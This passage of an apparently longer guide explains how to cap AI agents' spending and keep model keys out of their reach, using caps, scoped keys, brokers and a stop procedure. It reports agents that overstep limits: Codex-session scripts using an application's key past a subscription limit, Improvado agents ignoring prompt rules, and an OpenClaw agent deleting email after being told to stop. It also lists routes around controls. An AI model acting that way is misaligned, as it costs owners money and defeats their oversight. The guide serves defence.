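A spending limit covers one account, but the Codex incident involved three kinds of billing. Codex stopped at the subscription's limit and let the user choose between waiting and paying for more, but the scripts had already bypassed that choice. OpenAI treats ChatGPT workspace budgets and API spending separately, so setting a workspace budget doesn't limit API spending. Someone replying to the developer suggested that Codex should ask the user to approve a bounded amount before it moves from subscription to metered use. The developer agreed that this would help, but pointed out that a prompt in Codex can't stop a separate script that can read the key.

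Anthropic combines the two kinds of billing for subscribers who turn on usage credits. When a plan's allowance runs out, requests continue at pay-as-you-go prices until the subscriber reaches a separate monthly limit on this extra spending or, if automatic reload is off, until the credit runs out.

The scripts also used Google's Gemini, and a limit set at OpenAI doesn't apply there. An agent with a $600 limit at each of two providers can spend $1,200. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes budgets set at a gateway. These can apply to a model, a provider, a user or a team, so one budget can cover several providers, but only for calls that pass through the gateway.

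Spending limits can also fail to stop charges for rented machines. At Google Cloud, each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible: two that provide models and two that run code on demand. Resources that are already running, such as virtual machines and storage, continue to cost money after a cap takes effect. AWS budget actions can stop machines, but AWS warns that if a stopped machine is in a group with automatic scaling, the scaling system restarts or replaces it unless a second action removes the permissions that system uses.

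An agent that holds an administrator's key can also remove its organisation's hard spending limit. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a single request that deletes the limit using such a key. An ordinary model key shouldn't allow this.

Money is also a poor measure of what an agent can do. At the prices used earlier, $600 pays for 250 instances of Claude Fable 5.2 or 20,000 instances of GPT-6 Luna. A limit set a year ago may now allow much more work than intended. An agent can also do serious damage with very few calls, for example by deleting a database or sending customer data to the wrong place. A spending cap would have kept the ledger agent from disrupting live transactions only if it had stopped the agent before its first bad change.

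### What strict limits cost

OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic. If an agent and a customer-facing application share an organisation's limit, the agent can use up the allowance and take the application offline until the month ends or someone raises the limit. An attacker who can trigger expensive requests could do the same on purpose. Raising the limit requires someone with the right permissions to be available, and Google Cloud services may then need up to an hour to recover fully. The risk of an outage is probably why many companies prefer alerts. For a business that loses $10,000 an hour when its website is down, a few hundred dollars of wasted tokens may well be the smaller risk.

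Limits can also fail by blocking requests when spending is still below the cap. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reports 15 hours of refusals while the spending page showed ¥9,089, or 45% of the cap. The refusals ran from 31 August into 1 September, so even a correctly enforced monthly cap should have reset partway through. This is one user's account, and something other than the cap may have caused the refusals, but an application that depended on those requests would have been down either way.

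Separate limits reduce the conflict. A developer can put agents in their own project with a low hard limit, and leave the production project with alerts and a much higher hard limit. The organisation's limit still applies to everything, so it has to be high enough for both projects. This arrangement would not have stopped the July scripts early, because they used the application's key rather than the agents' key.

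A hard limit can also cut the agent off halfway through a task, such as moving a customer's records, and the agent can't clean up without another call. Provider alerts go to people, so the agent normally gets no warning. A developer can have the harness track spending and prompt the agent to save its progress and stop at, say, 80% of the budget. The provider's hard limit is then needed only if the agent or one of its scripts keeps calling the model.

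## How should a model key be issued and kept out of an agent's reach?

The safest arrangement is for the agent to have no model key. A broker outside its container adds a narrowly restricted key to each request, and refuses requests once the agent has used up its allowance. Weaker measures are still worth having because they limit the damage if the broker fails or someone leaves another key where the agent can reach it, and most take only a few minutes to set up.

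### A written instruction

The easiest measure is to state in the prompt which keys the agent may use and that it must stop when it reaches a limit. This helps when the agent would otherwise not consider who is paying, and clear rules made a large difference in Anthropic's sandbox test. But the agent can still break these rules, as Improvado's did.

Improvado now describes a prompt instruction as a request and a limit in the harness as a control. It cites OWASP, a security nonprofit, which advises developers to have the system that receives a request, rather than the model, decide whether to allow it. That seems right about enforcement, but instructions are still useful alongside a hard control because they can give the agent an approved way to stop when it reaches a cap.

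### A separate key for each agent

If each agent has its own key, the owner can see what each agent spends and revoke one key without stopping anything else. Improvado could do neither easily, because 161 scripts shared its key. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends a unique key for each team member and notes that the company's terms forbid sharing keys.

The identity behind the key matters too. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three types:

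- A personal key acts as its owner, with all of that person's roles and permissions.
- A service account key acts as a non-human identity that an administrator creates for a particular workload.
- A workspace key, an older type, acts as nobody in particular and keeps working after its creator leaves the company.

An unattended agent should have a service account key, since a personal key lets it do whatever its owner can do. But service account keys keep working after the employee who created them leaves, so somebody has to remember to remove them.

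Giving an agent a separate key doesn't limit what it can do with that key or stop it from using a different one, as happened when the Codex session used an application's key.

### Restricting what the key can do

The $14,000 theft from a three-person agency shows what an unrestricted key can cost. According to InfoQ, the team had been experimenting with a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models, and had reused existing keys that gave full access to Bedrock. In 2025, AWS had removed the switch for enabling individual models, so every model was available by default. The application was supposed to use Haiku, a small, cheap Claude model, and the team expected a bill under $100, but the attackers who stole the keys could use any Bedrock model.

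A Haiku-only restriction wouldn't have prevented the theft, but it would have made each stolen token cheaper. The saving depends on which models the attackers used. OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model costs 100 times as much as its least expensive, so tokens that cost $14,000 on the first would cost $140 on the second. Thieves could make up part of the difference by sending more requests, so the restriction works best with a rate limit. An agent with a key that works with every model could also run up a large bill by choosing the strongest one for a job that didn't need it.

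The main options at the two model providers and AWS are:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budget and access | A project | A workspace | A member account for each agent workload |
| Models | An allowlist or denylist for each project | Rate limits for each model in a workspace | Permission to call named models only |
| Network address | An allowlist for the organisation or project | An allowlist, possibly only on some plans | A condition in the access policy |
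| Lifetime | An expiry date, or short-lived tokens | From three hours upwards, or tokens lasting 1 minute to 24 hours | Temporary credentials from a role |
| Cutting off access | Revoke the key | Disable or delete the key, or archive the workspace | Remove the role's permissions |

Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that an owner can cap a workspace's monthly spending and limit its requests and tokens per minute for each model. An organisation can have 100 workspaces by default, so giving each long-running agent its own is realistic. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* describes allowlists and denylists of models for each project. An allowlist is safer, because a denylist permits any expensive model that OpenAI releases later.

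Owners can also restrict the operations a key allows. A key that can only request model output can't upload files or start large batch jobs. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* says that new keys have full permissions by default and that users can choose narrower ones, but the dialog doesn't offer this choice for service account keys. Doppler, whose software replaces old keys automatically, says service account keys always have full read and write access to their project. However, OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* describes creating a service account with no default role, then granting it only certain permissions through a group. These descriptions may differ because Doppler creates its service accounts more simply. It would be sensible to test a new key on an operation it shouldn't allow.

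**Network address.** An address allowlist makes a copied key useless on another machine. It doesn't stop a script on the agent's machine, because its requests come from the approved address. Changing the allowlist is also a slow way to cut off an agent, since OpenAI says changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* lists the feature as Enterprise-only, but its API documentation recommends it without mentioning a plan. Smaller customers should therefore check whether they have it.

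A related control can block keys from outside the company. Anthropic lets a customer's network proxy add a header listing the organisations whose accounts may be used, and refuses requests that use any other organisation's or person's key. This could stop an agent from using an employee's private Claude key, but not another of the company's own keys.

**Lifetime.** Keys often stay valid long after anyone needs them. The security company GitGuardian found that over 64% of the leaked credentials it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to Improvado. At Anthropic, the person creating a key chooses an expiry time, with presets from 3 hours to 30 days, and nobody can change it afterwards. Both providers let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys.

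Both also offer tokens that expire much sooner. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how this works:

1. The platform that runs a program, such as AWS or GitHub, gives it a signed statement of its identity.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks it against rules that the customer has set up, and returns a token tied to a service account.

The token lasts an hour by default, or ten minutes with the settings Anthropic's guided setup suggests. The lowest-tier rate limits for Claude Fable 5.2 allow about $8 of spending a minute, so someone who copied a ten-minute token could spend up to about $80.

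Short token lifetimes are much less useful against an agent that stays on the machine. Anthropic's client library requests a new token before the old one expires, and a script that can read the signed statement could do the same. By default, though, Anthropic accepts many of these statements only once. If a script used one first, the legitimate program's attempt would fail and appear in the authentication history, which might alert the owner.

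A developer who switches to short-lived tokens also has to remove the old key everywhere before the change takes effect. If the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` variable still contains a key, Anthropic's library uses it instead of the token from this process.

### Keys that can create more keys

None of these restrictions helps much if the agent can issue itself a new key. An agent should therefore never have an administrator's credentials, even if its job is to monitor the account.

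OpenAI's admin keys can't call models, but they can manage accounts and keys. Doppler's software uses one to create a service account with a new key, then deletes the previous service account to revoke its key. An agent with the same admin key could create a service account and keep using its key.

Anthropic's design is safer in one respect. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, administrators can rename keys and change their status through the API, but have to create them in the web console. There are still ways around this. A personal key that isn't tied to one workspace has the same permissions as its owner, so if the owner is an administrator, the key can both call models and manage the organisation. An administrator's login token can create service accounts and the rules that issue short-lived tokens to them, so it can be used to create credentials without creating a key.

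Disabling a key at Anthropic is reversible, so an agent with administrative access could presumably turn it back on. Deleting the key is permanent, which makes deletion the better choice if there is any doubt about what other access the agent has.

Developers could easily give an agent an admin key by accident. Anthropic's sample code for administrators reads the admin key from `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, the same variable Claude Code checks for a model key. Someone who manages the organisation from a terminal and then starts an agent there may give the agent control of the account. If an agent only needs to check spending limits, Anthropic's Enterprise plan offers a read-only permission for that.

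### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent behind a credential broker wants to send 50,000 input tokens to Claude Fable 5.2 and receive at most 4,000 output tokens. With a well-designed broker, the request goes like this:

1. The harness sends the request to the broker with a run token, a temporary credential that only this broker accepts.
2. The broker checks that the run token is valid, that it comes from the right container, and that the run may use this model and operation.
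3. It calculates the most the request could cost, which is $0.40 for input and $0.16 for output. If the run has at least $0.56 left, the broker sets that amount aside. Otherwise it refuses the request.
4. It removes the run token, adds the real key and sends the request to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic checks the key, runs the model and bills the account.
6. The answer turns out to be 1,000 tokens long, so the request cost $0.44. The broker records this, releases the other $0.12 and returns the answer to the harness.

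The broker has to set aside the money for a request before the request goes out. If the run had $0.60 left and sent two such requests at once, a broker that checked only past spending would approve both, and they could cost up to $1.12.

Many brokers don't count spending. They check who is asking, add the key and forward the request. A script that sends 1,000 of these requests would cost $440, and the broker would correctly authenticate every one. It would also forward a million requests, as long as the provider's limits allowed them.

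Aembit sells a broker that obtains short-lived Claude tokens and adds them to outgoing requests. A customer may be able to combine it with the gateways described in the previous section, which enforce spending caps.

The broker should add the key only to requests sent to the provider's address. Otherwise an agent could send a request to a server it controls and read the key there. The container's network also has to block direct connections to model providers, or the agent could bypass the broker with any other key it found.

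Brokers also protect against outsiders. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Misconfigured ones revealed the agent's entire configuration file, including its API keys. With a broker, an intruder would find only a run token that doesn't work from elsewhere, although they might still be able to spend money by giving the agent orders.

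The main drawback is that the broker becomes a valuable target, since it may hold the keys for every agent in a company. Restrictions on the keys still matter because they limit what an attacker who breaks into the broker can do.

### What Improvado's remedy shows

Improvado used a simpler method than a broker. It removed the key from one local file, which cut daily spending on the key by 99.4%, from about $278 to under $2.

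One expensive night doesn't explain the size of the drop. The five benchmark runs cost $4,167, or $278 a day over 15 days, so the company probably averaged over about two weeks. Without the $1,768 night, the other 14 days would average $171, and the drop would still be about 99%.

The drop in spending is good evidence that the spending depended on the agents being able to read that copy of the key, but much weaker evidence that removing a key solves the problem in general. The figure covers only one key, so it would miss any spending through another key the agents had found. Spending might also have dropped anyway because the benchmark was nearly finished. Improvado could address both doubts by publishing its total spending on models and the number of benchmark runs before and after the change.

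Still, removing an unnecessary key costs almost nothing, so a company doesn't need strong evidence to justify doing it.

### When an agent acquires something new

Brokers protect keys that someone has already issued, but an agent with permission to rent machines or open accounts can also obtain a new credential through an approved purchase, without anyone having checked it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to buy something shouldn't automatically include permission to use what the agent receives.

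Their system has six steps. For an agent that wants to rent a machine for $20, they would work roughly as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for the machine, and the system checks whether the task may acquire one from this provider for this purpose.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside the $20 so that no other purchase can use it.
3. **Dispatch.** It saves a record of the order and then sends it. After a crash, it can retry the same order without buying a second machine.
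4. **Quarantine.** The provider's response, including any password or key, goes into a vault that the agent can't read.
5. **Resolve.** The system asks the provider what the machine can actually do, such as which data it can read and which networks it can reach. If it can't find out, it assumes the worst case or refuses to continue.
6. **Activate.** It checks those abilities together with everything else the task already has. If the combination is acceptable, the agent receives a reference to the machine that works only through the broker.

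The system checks again before each protected action and issues a permit that works only once, so an approval from an hour ago doesn't carry over if the rules have since changed.

Zhu and Wang give three counterexamples to the idea that a spending limit is enough:

- A task may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the machine arrives with administrator rights and access to outside networks.
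- A task may have one active worker. The agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers, so it breaks the rule without spending anything.
- A task may hold one credential. The agent buys one and gets a refund, but the credential still works. Its budget is back to the full amount, so it buys another.

Their system traces each alias to whoever ultimately controls it and counts all the workers together. A refund changes only the payment record, so the credential still counts until the provider confirms that nobody can use it.

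The researchers tested the design on five kinds of resource, including API quotas, credentials and child agents. It accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker gave the same results for all 60. In a further test with Docker containers, both safe cases ran and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. The median time to process a complete sequence was about two milliseconds, excluding network and storage delays, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

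These results mainly show that the software follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang wrote both the system and the test cases, and no model tried to get around it. Even with 40 randomly chosen attacks, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The paper's proofs cover many more cases, but only if their assumptions hold.

The most important assumption is that every acquisition, and every use of what the agent acquires, passes through the broker. The tested setup excludes ordinary shell commands and direct network access, both of which the Codex session's scripts used in July. A coding agent usually needs a shell, so the operator would have to block the agent's other routes to the outside world before the guarantee was of much use.

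The design also needs more information than services provide. Zhu and Wang examined 32 public records from protocols for payments, tools and agents, and from a replication benchmark, and none contained everything the activation step requires. Cloud companies already cover part of the problem. For example, AWS requires one permission to start a machine and another to attach a particular role to it, which could have prevented the grant of administrator rights in the $20 example.

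If an agent only needs to call a model, it is simpler to give it no ability to buy anything else. The six steps seem more useful for agents that rent cloud machines or have wallets, because making purchases is part of their job.

### A setup for five subagents and $20

Suppose an agent can spend up to $20 and use up to five subagents to review a code repository with Claude Fable 5.2, and should finish within two hours. At the earlier estimate of $2.40 per instance, the main agent and five subagents would cost $14.40, leaving $5.60 for retries.

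The operator could prepare the run like this:

1. Create a workspace for the job with a $20 monthly spending limit and low rate limits.
2. Create a service account and a key that works only in this workspace and expires after three hours. The restriction to one workspace matters because every service account automatically has access to the organisation's default workspace.
3. Give the key to the broker and nobody else. If the account has an address allowlist, allow only the broker's address.
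4. Start the agent in a container that has no other keys, can reach only the broker, and doesn't restart automatically. The container must not have access to the host's container controls, or the agent could start another container outside its own.
5. Create six run tokens in the broker, one worth $5 for the main agent and five worth $3 each for the subagents.
6. Tell the agent its budget, and that it should save its work and report back if it runs out.

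When the main agent starts a subagent, the harness collects one of the five tokens from the broker, which has no sixth token to issue. Standard harnesses often send all their requests with a single credential, so using separate tokens may require custom work. A simpler option is to give the whole run one $20 allowance and limit subagents through the harness's settings.

Even with separate tokens, the broker can't strictly enforce a limit of five subagents. Each request is just text, so a script could hold several conversations through one token. But the broker can limit each token to one request at a time. However many conversations there are, no more than six requests will then be in progress, and together they can't cost more than $20.

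The provider's $20 limit is a backup in case the broker has the wrong prices or someone gets hold of the key. At OpenAI, a project with a hard limit, a one-model allowlist and an expiring key would do much the same.

To stop the run, the operator should:

1. Cancel all six run tokens, so that the broker refuses every new request. Up to six requests may still finish, and the account will pay for them.
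2. Delete the key at the provider, in case a copy exists outside the broker.
3. Stop the whole container from the host machine. This ends the agent's scripts and other child processes as well. Stopping only the agent's own program can leave its children running.
4. Look for scheduled jobs and machines outside the container if the agent had any way to create them.
5. Compare the provider's usage record with the broker's log. Requests that appear only in the provider's record mean that something used the key without going through the broker.
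6. Archive the workspace, which permanently ends every key created for it.

If the agent is damaging something, the operator should stop the container first and deal with the key afterwards, because a script that is deleting files may keep running without another model call.

Messaging an agent does not reliably stop it. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, watched an OpenClaw agent delete messages from her inbox. From her phone, she ordered it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was on.

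Rehearsing the procedure before giving an agent real work is worthwhile. The operator can run a harmless script that starts a child process to send a cheap request every few seconds, then follow the steps and check the provider's usage record to see when the requests stop.
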